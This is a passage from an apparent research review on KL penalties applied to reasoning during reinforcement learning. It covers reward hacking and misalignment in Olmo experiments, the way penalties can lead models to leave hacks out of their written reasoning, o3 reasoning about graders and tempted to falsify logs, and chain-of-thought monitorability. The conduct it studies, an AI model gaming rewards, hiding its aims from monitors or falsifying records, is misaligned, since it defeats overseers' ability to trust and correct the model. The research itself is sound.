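| Olmo 32B | Detailed | 0 | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| Olmo 32B | Subtle | 0 | 8.6 | 27 | 24 |
| Olmo 32B | Subtle | 0.1 | 4.4 | 10 | 16 |

The overall scores look low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They dropped two of the original six tests, but the published averages match the sum of the remaining four divided by six. Dividing by four would raise every overall score by 50%.

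With subtle hints, the larger Olmo model's misalignment score was about twice as high without the penalty as at β = 0.1. The smaller model's scores were nearly equal at β = 0 and β = 0.02, but this may not count against the penalty. One of the researchers told a reader that this model didn't learn to hack at β = 0 when it knew about the flaws only from the prompt. If so, its score of 4.0% doesn't measure misalignment caused by hacking. However, an appendix to the study reports similar hacking rates for this model at both values of β. Until someone resolves that conflict, the smaller model is poor evidence on whether the penalty reduces misalignment.

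To measure how much misalignment came from hacking, Golechha and colleagues trained the models on the same tasks with the flaws removed, but at β = 0.02. A hacking run at β = 0 differs from this baseline in both the hacking and the penalty, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of hacking.

In the follow-up, UK AISI found that models whose reasoning admitted the hacks had about three times the misalignment rate of models whose reasoning hid them. The misalignment rate was high without the penalty, and it was also high with the penalty when the researchers rewarded faithful reasoning. This suggests that the penalty lowers measured misalignment mainly by changing the written reasoning.

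This has at least two possible explanations. The researchers suggest that a model that hacks without mentioning it in its reasoning may have memorized a few tricks, while one that reasons about hacking learns something more general. A model that repeatedly writes that it will ignore an instruction and is then rewarded is also practicing disobedience. Another possibility is that the tests miss misalignment in models that have learned to leave their aims out of their reasoning, a limitation Golechha and colleagues acknowledge.

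*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines how OpenAI's o3 model reasons about graders and oversight. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, this reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples late in capabilities training but only 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing this reasoning down.

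*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests a way to reduce the misalignment without hiding the hacking. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on flawed coding problems, with five runs per condition. Learning to hack made the model more misaligned on tests that included two from AISI. When the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked but was about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues had seen no clear benefit from such prompts. However, they tested them at β = 0.02 and later found that they could expect somewhat more misalignment without a penalty, so the prompts may have had little misalignment to prevent.

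The AISI researchers are unsure how far their results apply to large training runs. The hacks in their experiments were few and easy to memorize, their largest model had 120 billion parameters, and they don't know which penalties the leading developers use. They recommend that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning also disclose any KL penalty applied to that reasoning.

### Keeping reasoning readable

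The usual argument for applying the KL penalty to reasoning tokens is that long RL can make them hard for people to read. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning. *Magistral* (2025) describes early experiments that often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. OpenAI found that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common in o3's reasoning during RL and increasingly referred to whoever might be overseeing or grading the model. Spotting these terms took extensive manual review.

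A KL penalty should discourage such changes, since the reference model rarely writes this way, but its effect is small at common settings. DeepSeek already used a penalty when training R1-Zero, with β = 0.001. For a word that the policy uses 100 times as often as the reference, GRPO's penalty amounts to a reward of about −0.001, while the normalized advantage of a response typically has a magnitude around 1. If mixing languages helps the model even slightly, the task reward easily outweighs the penalty. DeepSeek also reset the reference during the run, so later references may have mixed languages themselves.

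Mixing languages seems to help in some cases. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through RL and found that its measure of language mixing on English mathematics problems rose from 25% to 100%. Mixed responses scored higher than single-language responses to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A penalty that kept the reasoning in the language of the question could therefore reduce accuracy somewhat.

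The penalty may also slow other kinds of deterioration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty instead of for correct answers, which made their reasoning collapse. A penalty with β = 0.005 kept responses longer and more varied for a while but didn't prevent the collapse.

Developers who want readable reasoning have mostly rewarded it directly. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, and *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* still found some mixing in the finished model. *Magistral* added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, which nearly eliminated mixing without hurting performance. If a response to an English task mixed in other languages, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) set its reward 10 points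 below the lowest score in the batch.

Readable reasoning can still be a poor guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and predicts that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are already weakening. These trends concern training as a whole, so they don't show whether a KL penalty would help or hurt monitorability.

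In their follow-up, the AISI researchers used a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which predicts unfaithful reasoning when the text that scores well can't also describe what the model does to earn its task reward. A direct reward for writing in English has the advantage of avoiding this conflict, because a model can describe a hack in English as easily as an honest solution. A KL penalty toward a model that rarely plans hacks can cause the conflict, because it penalizes honest descriptions of a hack in any language.
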